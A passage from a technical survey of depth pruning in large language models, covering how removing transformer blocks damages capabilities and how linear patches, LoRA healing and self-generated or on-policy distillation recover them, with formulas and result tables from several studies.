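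Safety and knowledge look less robust after correcting for chance. The safety scores keep between 29% and 64% of their margin over guessing, and the pruned model refused fewer unsafe prompts in all four families. Only SmolLM2 keeps most of its knowledge score. The figures for Llama and OLMo are uncertain because even the unpruned models scored only 7 and 11 points above guessing, or about 21 and 33 questions out of 300.

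Dhoka and colleagues also measured whether the four models lose their capabilities in the same order. They ranked the six capabilities in each family from most to least damaged and computed Kendall's coefficient of concordance. Leaving aside a small adjustment for ties, this is

$$W = \frac{12}{n^3-n}\sum_{c}\left(\bar R_c - \frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2$$

where $n = 6$ is the number of capabilities and $\bar R_c$ is the average rank of capability $c$ over the four families. Identical rankings give 1. If every capability had the same average rank, 3.5, the result would be 0.

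$W$ is 0.92 with raw retention, which suggests that damage follows nearly the same order in every model, but it falls to 0.62 with chance-corrected retention. Much of the difference comes from knowledge, which on Llama moves from the least damaged capability to the most damaged. By average corrected rank, function calling (1.62) and mathematics (2.12) are the most damaged, followed by structured output (3.25), knowledge (3.75), safety (5.00) and instruction following (5.25). Agreement at this level would still be unlikely by chance (p = 0.012), but it supports only the conclusion that function calling and mathematics are among the worst hit in every model, while the order of the rest depends on the model.

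Lighter cuts hurt the same two capabilities. With four of its 28 blocks removed, Qwen kept none of its function calling and 1% of its mathematics. Llama lost less with one of its 16 blocks removed, keeping at least 75% of every capability except mathematics, which fell to 35%. Its GSM8K accuracy dropped from 0.475 to about 0.17.

### Removing one block at a time

Larger models collapse too. When Shrestha and colleagues removed eight of the 32 blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% after losing seven of its 28 blocks, even though the researchers had chosen those blocks by how little their removal hurt performance on GSM8K's training questions.

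To find where the damage comes from, they deleted one block at a time from these two models and Mistral-7B, then had each shortened model write answers to GSM8K, HumanEval+ and XSUM. They mostly left the first block out of the comparison; removing it gives poor results throughout.

Some blocks were nearly dispensable, including early blocks in Qwen and some of the deeper ones in Llama. Removing certain other single blocks caused sharp drops in mathematics and code. The positions of these critical blocks differed between model families, and between tasks within a family, so they can't be inferred from one model to another. Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues found a related problem when they compared ways of scoring blocks in *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs*. With scores that adapt to the task, a gain on one task could mean a loss on another.

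XSUM scores stayed mostly stable, falling only when the missing block made the model's writing degenerate in general. Men and colleagues saw XSUM scores collapse in two models after removing nine blocks, possibly because a cut that large also disrupts fluent writing. They did not measure repetition, so this is a guess.

The effects of removing single blocks do not simply add up. Removing either of two blocks may do no harm as long as the other remains. Shrestha and colleagues use their single-block experiments to identify kinds of failure, and do not claim that the results predict the effect of removing more blocks.

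### Repetitive text explains only part of the loss

A damaged model often repeats the same phrase until it reaches the length limit. It then cannot finish a solution, so this repetition might explain the losses in mathematics and code. Shrestha and colleagues checked this with two measures.

The first is 4-gram repetition. A 4-gram is a run of four consecutive tokens, and the usual definition is

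$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct 4-grams}}{\text{number of 4-grams}}$$

A text of 103 tokens contains 100 4-grams. If only 60 of them are distinct, the repetition is 0.4. This measure is computed on one answer at a time, so it can't show whether a model gives nearly the same answer to every question. Self-BLEU4 measures that similarity between answers. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation measure of how many of a text's short token sequences also occur in a reference text, and it uses the model's other answers as the references. A high value means the answers vary little.

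Removing blocks near either end of the model was especially likely to disrupt the text. Repetition and loss of accuracy did not always occur together. Removing block 2 from Qwen increased repetition and lowered task scores, as the looping explanation predicts. But near the sharpest drops in mathematics and code scores in Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely normal. Removing block 24 from Mistral sharply increased repetition while task scores held, because the model gave a valid answer before it started rambling.

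One pruned model gave a fluent answer to a word problem but got the arithmetic wrong. The problem was about 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day. The model set out every step correctly, but it multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 to get the weekly total and wrote 2,448 instead of 2,548. The pruned Qwen also made many more errors on sums with single-digit answers, which are too short to contain a loop.

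### Repairs that need no retraining

The least-squares matrix of Yun and colleagues is one way to correct the hidden state at a cut. Other groups have tried different corrections, some with far fewer fitted parameters.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, correct only the magnitude of the hidden state. For each of its dimensions $k$ they compute the ratio

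$$d_k = \frac{\sum_t \left|x^{(\ell^*+n)}_{t,k}\right|}{\sum_t \left|x^{(\ell^*)}_{t,k}\right|}$$

over the tokens $t$ of a calibration text, where $x^{(\ell^*)}$ is the hidden state before the deleted span and $x^{(\ell^*+n)}$ the one after it. Multiplying dimension $k$ by $d_k$ then gives the next block values of roughly the size it expects.

A few tokens spoil this scheme. The marker at the start of a text, for instance, can have values above 1,000 in some dimensions, so a ratio that suits it does not suit ordinary words. Chen and colleagues therefore rotate the hidden state with a Hadamard matrix $H$, which spreads each huge value over many dimensions. They compute the ratios in the rotated space, apply them there, and rotate back:

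$$x_{\text{new}} = x\,H D H^{\top}$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the ratios. The three matrices multiply out in advance to a single one, which sits at the cut. For a 7-billion-parameter model the whole calculation takes about 30 seconds.

Each ingredient was tested on Llama-2-7B with nine of its 32 blocks removed. Perplexity is averaged over three text collections, and accuracy over nine question-answering tests.

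| Version | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 11.7 | 70.0% |
| Blocks removed | 56.1 | 56.5% |
| With scaling | 33.7 | 58.6% |
| With scaling and rotation | 30.3 | 59.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from plain scaling. The full patch undoes 58% of the rise in perplexity but recovers only 19% of the lost accuracy, so perplexity alone would make the patch look much better than it is. The patch also can't make up for a badly placed cut. Llama-3-8B without blocks 23 to 29, counting from zero, scored 44.3% on the same nine tests, and the patch raised that to 54.3%. Moving the cut one block earlier gave 61.5% without a patch.

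Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, fit a full matrix instead and place it where it adds no parameters. The last block before the cut normally outputs $y + m$, where $y$ is the hidden state after its attention part and $m$ is the output of its feed-forward part. They look for a matrix $T$ such that $y + mT$ comes close to what the deleted span would have produced. With squared error as the measure of closeness, the answer is

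$$T^* = (M^{\top}M)^{-1}M^{\top}(L - Y)$$

where the rows of $M$, $Y$ and $L$ hold $m$, $y$ and the deleted span's output for each calibration token. The feed-forward part ends with a matrix multiplication of its own, so $T$ can merge into the existing weights.

On ten multiple-choice tests, Llama-2-7B cut by 25% kept 89.9% of its average score with this formula. A variant that maximizes cosine similarity instead kept 92.5%. This variant has no closed formula, so Shopkhoev and colleagues find $T$ with a gradient-based optimizer and leave every other weight unchanged. They cite 92.0% for a rival method after retraining.

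The matrix accounts for only a small part of that 92.5%. Men and colleagues made a cut of about the same size with no repair, and their model kept 86% on a largely overlapping set of tests. Some abilities also stayed damaged. For example, accuracy at choosing the right Chinese idiom fell from 41.6% to 25.2%. Shopkhoev and colleagues found that penalizing large entries in $T$ improved accuracy but worsened perplexity, and that heavy cuts need retraining anyway.

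The lightest repair adds just two numbers per block. Hu and colleagues observed that after a cut, the mean and spread of the values leaving the later blocks drift away from those in the original model. They correct the output $x$ of each later block with

$$A(x) = \frac{\sigma}{\hat\sigma}\,(x - \hat\mu) + \mu$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that block's output in the unpruned model, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are those in the pruned one.

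The correction helps more when more blocks are removed. On C4, it lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 9.13 to 9.09 with a tenth of the blocks removed, from 16.1 to 15.3 with 30% removed, and from 59.5 to 41.2 with half removed. A short LoRA run erased most of this advantage. With half the blocks removed, perplexity after training was 18.8 with the correction and 19.3 without it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the gains on multiple-choice tests are smaller. With half its blocks removed and the correction in place, the model averaged 43.9% on five such tests, where guessing gives 35% and the unpruned model scores 69.0%.

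Siddiqui and colleagues approximated removed blocks with an added constant vector or a low-rank linear map, both of which need a little training. They report MMLU gains of up to five points for the initial blocks.

All these results come from perplexity and multiple-choice tests. Dhoka and colleagues tested the linear patch on their six capabilities and found that it restored part of function calling and structured output. But in every family, its capped mean retention was 0.13 to 0.28 below that of ordinary healing, here a LoRA run on one million tokens divided equally among six kinds of training data. According to their damage table, models with no repair score roughly 0.3 to 0.5 below the same run. The patch takes little compute and is better than leaving the cut alone, but it is a poor substitute for even a short training run.

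Every linear repair described here changes each token's hidden state separately, so it cannot supply information that the deleted blocks' attention would have brought in from other tokens.

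## What does a short fine-tuning run bring back?

A short fine-tuning run restores most of a shortened model's ability to predict ordinary text, but much less of the accuracy it lost on tests. Once too many blocks are missing, it restores almost none of that accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from Gromov and colleagues, who removed blocks from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and then briefly fine-tuned them.

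### Seven models healed on web text

For each model, they removed larger and larger spans of blocks, chosen by angular distance, and healed every shortened model with QLoRA on web text from C4. Each run had 5,000 steps of 16 sequences. Sequences were 2,048 tokens long for the smaller models and 4,096 for the larger ones, for totals of 164 and 328 million tokens. They added trainable matrices only to the feed-forward modules, so the attention weights did not change.

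| Model | Blocks | Training tokens | LoRA rank | Share removed when MMLU falls to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 164 million | 2 | 45–55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 328 million | 64 | 45–55% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 328 million | 8 | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 164 million | 4 | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 164 million | 64 | 25% |
| Qwen-7B | 32 | 164 million | 64 | 20% |
| Qwen-14B | 40 | 328 million | 64 | 20% |

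The paper gives one range for the whole Llama-2 family. MMLU accuracy stays roughly flat up to the share of blocks removed in the last column, then drops steeply to chance. Accuracy is roughly flat before the drop even without any training. Healing keeps it slightly closer to the original there, and slightly more blocks can be removed before the drop. Beyond the drop, accuracy stays at chance even after training on hundreds of millions of tokens of web text.

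Healing helped more on BoolQ, which tests yes/no questions about a supplied passage. Without healing, the models lost clearly more accuracy there than on MMLU, and training restored much of it, again only up to a threshold of 20% to 55% depending on the model. Healing would therefore look nearly optional to an experimenter who tested only MMLU and essential to one who tested only BoolQ.

The larger Llama models tolerated cuts better. Gromov and colleagues guess that small models may have been trained for longer relative to their size, which leaves less redundancy in their weights, or that deep models may have more blocks that they can do without. Neither guess fits the Qwen models well, since the 14-billion-parameter version has as many blocks as Llama-2-13B but fails after losing less than half as many as Llama-2-13B can lose.

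Without healing, the next-token prediction loss jumps to the level of random guessing at about the same share of removed blocks at which the MMLU score falls to chance. After healing, however, the loss returns to near the unpruned level and rises slowly, in nearly a straight line, as more blocks are removed.

### Low loss without the accuracy

Before recovery training, loss and accuracy worsen together, so you can predict one from the other. After training, you no longer can. A healed Llama-2 with 60% of its blocks removed predicts C4 text tolerably but answers MMLU questions at chance level. Perplexity may be a fair guide to damage in models that haven't been retrained, but after recovery training it cannot show that other abilities have returned.

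The models were both trained and tested on C4, so some of the lower loss may be adaptation to that text, as in Garcia's experiment with WikiText-2. The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which need no specialist knowledge, so losing that knowledge may barely raise it. If one token in a hundred depends on knowledge that removing the blocks destroyed, and the loss on those tokens rises by 2, the average rises by only 0.02 and perplexity by 2%.

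Gromov and colleagues healed pruned copies of Mistral-7B with LoRA matrices of different ranks. Lower ranks, which limit how much fine-tuning can change the model, generally gave higher MMLU accuracy but a worse loss on C4. Choosing the healed copy with the lowest C4 loss would therefore have tended to select one that was worse at answering questions. The differences in MMLU were small when they chose the blocks to remove by angular distance, and clearer when they simply removed the deepest ones.

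Gromov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They trained most models at the same peak learning rate as in pretraining, and C4 is probably of lower quality than the companies' own pretraining data. "Overfitting" may not be quite the right word, because the models with higher ranks also did better on C4 text outside their training data. The models seem to have adapted to C4-like text in general and lost some of what they had learned before.

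Healing can do net harm. The experimenters started every model at rank 64. When this clearly made a model perform worse than with no healing, they tried other ranks and kept the one with the best MMLU score. For Llama-2-7B, that was rank 2. Mistral-7B also needed a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, a hundredth of the rate for most of the others. Choosing the rank by MMLU gives the healed models a slight advantage on that test, so the modest benefit of healing there may be even smaller than measured. Chance in the training runs is less of a concern, since changing the random seed made no meaningful difference for Llama-2-13B.

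Nobody has fully explained why healing smooths the loss but leaves the sharp drop in accuracy, and Gromov and colleagues list this among their open questions. The way accuracy is counted may play a part. A model gets a point only if it gives the right letter the highest probability, so a small, steady decline in that probability can abruptly turn a correct answer into a wrong one. But this should happen to different questions after different numbers of blocks are removed, so overall accuracy would fall gradually. For accuracy to fall this steeply, many questions have to fail together, which suggests that the model has lost something they all depend on, such as the ability to connect an answer with its letter.

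### Does healing only repair the join?

Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing repairs the damage where the two remaining parts of the model meet, and does not add knowledge. They base this on a comparison of two ways of cutting Llama-2-70B. When they removed the span of blocks with the smallest angular distance, the model worked fairly well even before healing. When they removed the deepest blocks apart from the last, it failed almost at once. After healing, the two versions performed about equally. A short training run would have this effect if the surviving blocks in both versions still held the knowledge and the versions differed mainly in how badly the join fitted.

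The second half of the claim, that healing adds no knowledge, has good support. If C4 were teaching the models the facts that MMLU asks about, accuracy should rise above guessing in the heavily cut models too, and it does not. The adapters are also tiny. In Llama-2-7B, each feed-forward part has three matrices of 4,096 by 11,008 weights. At rank 2, the trainable numbers per block come to

$$3 \times 2 \times (4{,}096 + 11{,}008) = 90{,}624$$

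next to 135 million frozen ones. That is enough to adjust how a block responds to its input, but leaves little room for new facts.

The first half is harder to defend. Two models trained on the same text would also converge if the training repaired something more general than the join. The experimenters placed adapters in all the surviving blocks, so their result cannot show where the useful changes took place. The repair need not happen at the join, since any later block could learn to compensate for the error.

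Dhoka and colleagues ran a more direct test on their four small models. They compared three versions of the healing run, each using 300,000 tokens, with LoRA on only the blocks bordering a gap, LoRA on every block, or full tuning of the last three blocks. Training only around the gaps did not give the best result in any of the four model families. This counts against the idea that all the damage is at the join, but not decisively, because each version ran only once and the restricted version had far fewer trainable weights.

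The linear patch points the same way, since it corrects the hidden state exactly at the join and still fell well short of LoRA healing. Because it treats each token separately, though, a better repair at the same place might do more. Gromov and colleagues suggest one themselves in a footnote. It would add a second term to the training loss,

$$L_{\text{aux}} \sim \left(x^{(\ell^*+n)}_{\text{original}} - x^{(\ell^*)}_{\text{pruned}}\right)^2$$

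which compares the hidden state that the first block after the gap received in the original model with the one it receives now. This would train the earlier blocks to supply what the later ones expect. The unpruned model has to stay in memory during training, and the weight of the extra term is one more setting to tune. They did not try it.

The uneven recovery also suggests that removing blocks does more damage than a bad join between the surviving ones. Dhoka and colleagues found that a LoRA run on a million tokens raised function calling from at most 5% of its original score to between 54% and 97%. Such a fast recovery suggests that the ability had survived and lacked only a working connection, although the training data did include examples of function calls. The data also included mathematics, but mathematics rose from at most 7% of its original score to only between 15% and 38%. If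 a bad join were the only damage, and the training had fixed it, both abilities should have recovered. Healing probably repairs the fit between the surviving blocks quickly, but some of what the removed blocks did is still missing afterwards.

### Which weights to train

LoRA on all blocks is the usual choice because it uses few computing resources, and for some time few people questioned it. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared it with an older approach that fully trains a few parts of the model and freezes the rest. The trained parts were the output head (the large matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary) and up to three of the last surviving blocks.

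Three models each had the last eight of their 32 blocks removed and were then trained for 12.7 million tokens on Alpaca-cleaned, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would average about 31%.

| Weights trained | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | 54.8% | 59.7% | 63.0% |
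| QLoRA, all blocks | 45.6% | 48.0% | 51.7% |
| LoRA, all blocks | 49.1% | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Output head only | 49.5% | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| Head and last block | 50.5% | 53.8% | 57.3% |
| Head and last three blocks | 50.6% | 54.5% | 58.1% |

Training the head alone beats LoRA on all three models. Training some blocks as well helps further, though blocks after the first add little. On Llama, training the head and three blocks keeps 92% of the original score, while LoRA keeps 84%. Correcting for chance widens the gap, to about 85% against 68%. QLoRA is always last, 1 to 3.5 points behind LoRA. Gromov and colleagues used QLoRA throughout, so their results may underestimate how much healing can recover.

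Tuning whole blocks was faster than LoRA, even though for Llama it trains 1.18 billion weights and LoRA trains only 15.7 million. Training took 2.2 hours on two GPUs, compared with 2.9 hours for LoRA and 4.8 for QLoRA, because updates only have to be computed back through the last three blocks. It used about as much memory as LoRA, 48 gigabytes compared with 46. Only QLoRA, at 14 gigabytes, fits on a much smaller machine.

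Lu and colleagues also gave the unpruned Llama the same training. LoRA raised its score from 63.0% to 63.5%, and tuning the head and last three blocks raised it to 63.4%. The data alone therefore adds almost nothing, and tuning the head and last three blocks beats LoRA only when the model has been pruned.

Most of that advantage comes from a few tests. On Llama, tuning the head and last three blocks beats LoRA by 13 points on HellaSwag and by 11 on the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions. The difference is two points on MMLU and less than one on its Chinese counterpart. The reason may be how the tests are scored. MMLU is normally scored by the letter the model chooses, while HellaSwag and ARC are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to whole written answers. Scoring whole answers depends more on good word-by-word prediction, which a misfitting output head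 would spoil. This explanation is only a guess, but it fits the large effect of training the head.

Dhoka and colleagues adapted the recipe to their small models and got a different result. With a million tokens of training data, full tuning of the last three blocks matched LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B (capped mean retention of 0.83 versus 0.82) but scored 0.05 to 0.18 lower on the other three families. On Qwen, the weakest capability kept 6% of its original score after full tuning of the last three blocks and 21% after LoRA. Llama was again the exception, with its weakest capability keeping 49% after tuning of the last three blocks and 38% after LoRA.

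The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Dhoka and colleagues froze the output head. In three of their four families, the head shares a matrix with the table that turns input words into vectors, so training the head would also have changed those vectors. Lu and colleagues left Gemma out of their comparison for the same reason. Freezing the head removes the part of the recipe that was enough on its own to beat LoRA.

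The two groups also removed blocks from different places. Lu and colleagues removed blocks from the end, including the final one, so the only join in their models is between the last surviving block and the output head. Their method trains both sides of it. Dhoka and colleagues removed blocks by Block Influence, which often leaves joins earlier in the model. Counting from zero, their Llama lost blocks 12 and 13 of 16, so its last three surviving blocks are 11, 14 and 15, which include both sides of the join. The other three families each have a second join among the blocks that stay frozen when only the last three are tuned: after block 12 in Qwen, block 5 in SmolLM2 and block 7 in OLMo. Tuning the last three blocks therefore kept up with LoRA only in the family where it reached every join. Four families are too few to establish this as a rule, and neither group tested it, but it would be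 easy to check by cutting one copy of a model near the end and another in the middle.

The learning rates also differ. Lu and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for both methods. Dhoka and colleagues used $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for LoRA, twenty times as high, and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the last three blocks. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full tuning, so Lu and colleagues' rate may have been too low for it. Another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the reason LoRA did worse. When they removed Llama's eight blocks one at a time, with a LoRA run after each, accuracy reached 54.4%. That was less than two points better than a single LoRA run, and well below the 58.1% from a single run on the head and last three blocks. A higher rate might have helped more than extra runs, but nobody has tried it on these models.

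Finally, the two studies used different tests. All eight in the first are multiple-choice, while five of the six in the second require the model to generate text. A method that mainly improves the last step, from hidden state to word, could raise multiple-choice scores and still leave the model unable to complete a calculation. The studies also differ in model size and training data, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

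In a later version of the paper, for ICLR 2026, Lu and colleagues add a theoretical argument based on gradient flow. They report that their method beats earlier ones by 5.62% to 17.27% on Llama-3.1-8B and by 4.34% to 9.59% on Llama-3-70B. These margins compare whole methods, including the choice of blocks to remove. The largest margin matches a comparison in the 2024 version, where Block Influence followed by LoRA scored 40.8%. Removing the last eight blocks and using LoRA gives 52.7%, so about 12 of the 17 points come from removing different blocks and about 5 from training different weights.

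For a new model, running a short trial takes less effort than working out which study applies. The 300,000-token runs by Dhoka and colleagues correctly showed whether to train LoRA or the last three blocks in every family except Llama, where the choice hardly mattered. The three trial runs for each family together used fewer tokens than one full healing run. Choosing the wrong method could lose more than they gained by healing with 4.48 million tokens instead of one million.

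### Two more measurements on 7-billion-parameter models

Two other groups retrained models after merging blocks, a close relative of deleting them. Yang, Cao and Zhao (2024), in *LaCo*, fold a run of $m$ blocks into the block before it by adding up the differences between their weights:

$$\theta_\ell^* = \theta_\ell + \sum_{k=1}^{m}(\theta_{\ell+k} - \theta_\ell)$$

Here $\theta_\ell$ stands for all the weights of block $\ell$. The $m$ later blocks are then removed. This reduced both Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B from 32 blocks to 23. The experimenters trained all the remaining weights on about a billion tokens, far more than most healing runs use.

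Llama's average over a broad set of tests, nearly all of them multiple-choice, had fallen from 46.6 to 37.5, and training raised it to 40.3, recovering a little under a third of the drop. Baichuan's average had fallen from 56.5 to 41.8, and after training on 1.25 billion tokens, half English and half Chinese, it fell further, to 40.5. Yet both models' training losses settled close to the values published for the originals, at about 1.6 for Llama (originally 1.75) and 2.0 for Baichuan (originally 1.9). Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models recover quickly. The comparison is loose because the losses come from different collections of text, and Baichuan's test scores contradict the claim of quick recovery. Yang and colleagues suspect that their training text differed too much from Baichuan's original data.

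In *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) merge blocks in a similar way but decide step by step how many to combine, stopping when the model's output drifts too far from the original's. They shrank Llama-2-7B by a fifth, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 50,000 Alpaca examples. This short run raised average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests from 57.4% to 61.9%. The unpruned model scores 66.8%, so fine-tuning recovered about 48% of the loss.

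The same LoRA training helped two competing methods less. It added 2.0 points after LLM-Pruner, which prunes width, and 2.9 points after the block removal method of Kim and colleagues, recovering about 21% and 26% of their respective losses. Before training, LLM-Pruner's model scored about 57.2%, almost the same as the merged model. Pruned models with nearly the same score can evidently differ considerably in how much they recover from a short run, so ranking pruning methods by their scores before training can lead to choosing the wrong one.

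## Does the choice of training data change what comes back?

A pruned model usually recovers more capability when it is trained on answers from the original, unpruned model than on answers from people or other models. It also recovers mainly the skills that its training prompts cover.

### Why a model's own answers may suit it

Fine-tuning on written answers lowers the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. If the answers come from a distribution $q$, this average has two parts:

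$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which moves the model towards the source of the answers. If the unpruned model wrote them, the target is exactly the behaviour that block removal disturbed. With answers from any other source, even an undamaged model would have to change to reach the target. A pruned model then has to recover lost capability and learn a new way of writing at the same time, and it may lose skills that the new data doesn't exercise (catastrophic forgetting).

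A rival explanation is that the unpruned model's answers are better. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022, wrote the answers in Alpaca, and a newer 8-billion-parameter model may well write better ones. Training on answers of equal quality from an unrelated model would separate the two explanations, but the experiments below mostly change authorship and quality together.

### Self-data distillation

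Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*, applied the idea to models with missing blocks. The unpruned model sees each prompt with its reference answer $y$ and rewrites the answer in its own words as $\tilde y$. A check then decides which version to keep:

$$\tilde y' = \begin{cases} \tilde y & \text{if the final result in } \tilde y \text{ matches } y \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

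The pruned model trains on the rewritten answers with LoRA. The main experiment used angular distance to choose which spans of blocks to remove from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data was 50,000 examples from OpenMathInstruct, a collection of math problems. One copy of the pruned model trained on the published solutions and another on the rewritten ones. The averages below cover GSM8K and five multiple-choice tests.

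| Blocks removed | GSM8K, no training | GSM8K, published solutions | GSM8K, rewritten solutions | Average, no training | Average, published | Average, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.6 | – | – | 69.4 | – | – |
| 2 | 67.4 | 45.0 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| 4 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 69.4 | 64.1 | 58.7 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 43.8 | 66.6 | 51.8 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 57.7 | 48.9 | 53.0 | 59.9 |
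| 10 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 44.6 | 46.4 | 47.6 | 55.9 |

With two blocks missing, the model hardly needed repair, and training it on the published solutions lowered its GSM8K score by 22 points. After this training, it scored about 44% whether two, four or six blocks were missing. This suggests that the solutions limited its score more than the missing blocks did. Training the unpruned model on the same solutions would test this directly.

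With six blocks removed, average retention was 91.2% with the rewritten solutions and 81.7% with the published ones. Training raised the average by 11.5 points, 10.9 of which came from GSM8K. The five multiple-choice tests had lost 6.2 points on average and regained only 0.7. Both kinds of training lowered MMLU accuracy, from 67.4% to 65.0% with rewritten solutions and to 60.0% with published ones. So on tests unlike the training data, the main benefit of training on the model's own wording was a smaller loss of accuracy.

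Mistral-7B gained less. Its GSM8K accuracy was 48.8% before pruning and 0.8% after six blocks were removed. Training on the published solutions raised it to 20.5%, and training on the rewritten ones raised it to 28.1%. The checking rule may partly explain this, since a model weaker at mathematics probably fails the check more often, which leaves more of the published text in its training data.

Thangarasa and colleagues compared sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) of the models' GSM8K answers to test whether the output distribution stayed closer to the original model's. Answers after self-data distillation were more similar to the unpruned model's, and the similarity varied less. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because a model trained on another model's phrasing will resemble it whether or not that makes it more accurate.

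They also merged two healed copies, one trained on OpenMathInstruct and one on Alpaca, by interpolating between their weights. With six blocks missing, the merged model kept 93.3% of the original average, compared with 91.9% for a single copy trained on a mixture with the same number of examples. With ten blocks missing, the figures were 80.7% and 80.5%.

The merged models also served as drafters in speculative decoding, where a small model proposes several tokens and a large one accepts those before the first it rejects. With ten blocks missing, the drafter for Llama-3.1-70B advanced the text by 1.55 tokens per step before healing and 3.25 after, compared with 5.01 for the unpruned 8-billion-parameter model. Healing recovered about 70% of the loss on mathematics, which half of the training data covered, but only about 30% on question answering.

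### The same comparison on four model families

Shrestha and colleagues dropped the rewriting step. They had the unpruned models answer each prompt without seeing a reference, and kept every answer, right or wrong, because the aim was to imitate the original model's output. They removed about 25% of the blocks from four models and healed them with QLoRA on either roughly 50,000 Alpaca prompts or roughly 90,000 from Dolci, a newer instruction dataset.

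On Llama-3.1-8B with blocks chosen for removal by Block Influence, self-generated Alpaca answers raised mean retention on seven multiple-choice tests from 0.655 to 0.914. This is the most striking gain but also the least certain, because the 0.655 comes from a LoRA training run by Lu and colleagues, and differences between the two groups' training runs could explain part of the gain. With Dolci, the gain was much smaller, from 0.878 to 0.903.

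The next table compares mean retention after healing on Dolci prompts with the published answers and with self-generated ones. The last column is calculated from the individual scores and leaves out XSUM, so it covers only mathematics and code.

| Model | Multiple choice | Four generative tests | Mathematics and code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.878 → 0.903 | 0.322 → 0.634 | 0.407 → 0.594 |
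| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.784 → 0.805 | 0.391 → 0.468 | 0.249 → 0.337 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.785 → 0.821 | 0.227 → 0.421 | 0.279 → 0.540 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.829 → 0.859 | 0.285 → 0.455 | 0.121 → 0.315 |

Training on self-generated answers helped every model, and helped generative tasks much more than multiple choice. More than half of Llama's generative gain came from summarization, where retention rose from 0.068 to 0.754. Its mathematics retention also rose, from 0.469 to 0.758. Qwen gained least, partly because it could already summarize well after training on the published answers, but its gain in mathematics and code was also the smallest. Mistral's 0.540 looks better than it is because it includes a retention of 0.715 on MBPP+, where the pruned model solved 9.3% of the problems and the unpruned model solved only about 13%.

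In one clear exception, self-generated answers lowered mean generative retention from 0.321 to 0.298 when the experimenters removed Llama's blocks in reverse order and healed it on Alpaca. Mathematics improved, but summarization fell from 0.638 to 0.179. The baseline again came from Lu and colleagues.

### Letting the pruned model write the answers

When the pruned model trains on the unpruned model's answers, it only continues text that the unpruned model wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch. The pruned model writes an answer, the unpruned model supplies its next-token probabilities at every position, and the pruned model trains to match them.

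*ShortOPD* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with nine of its 36 blocks removed. Each method used the same prompts and the same number of training steps.

| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval | Mean of eight generative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Dataset answers | 25.9 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Unpruned model's answers | 32.8 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
| Dataset answers with the unpruned model's probabilities | 29.3 | 29.3 | 30.5 |
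| Pruned model's answers with the unpruned model's probabilities | 62.7 | 43.9 | 48.5 |
| Unpruned model, for comparison | 88.1 | 75.0 | 75.2 |

Training the pruned model on the unpruned model's answers instead of the dataset's raised scores by about 7 points on average. On-policy training, in which the pruned model writes the text and the unpruned model corrects it token by token, raised them by another 20. The methods used different amounts of computing, though, because on-policy training has to generate new text throughout.

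Much of that text is useless at first. In an early trial, between 55% and 75% of the answers ended in a repeated phrase. When the unpruned model is given a long repetition, it mostly predicts more of it, so its predictions do little to correct the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore shorten the answers while repetition is common and lengthen them again as it subsides. The whole run took 8.5 hours on eight GPUs.

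The ranking of the methods that need less compute is less consistent. On Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, training on the dataset's answers gave an average score of 35.5, and training on the unpruned model's answers gave 33.9. This gap was smaller than usual.

*ReCal* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured token by token how much of the original distribution comes back, though on Qwen3 models with narrower feed-forward parts and every block in place. Before retraining, a fifth of the tokens accounted for more than 80% of the divergence from the unpruned model. On those tokens, training on the unpruned model's answers cut the mean divergence from 2.11 to 0.71. A further on-policy stage brought it to 0.63, still nearly three times the level of the next-worst fifth.

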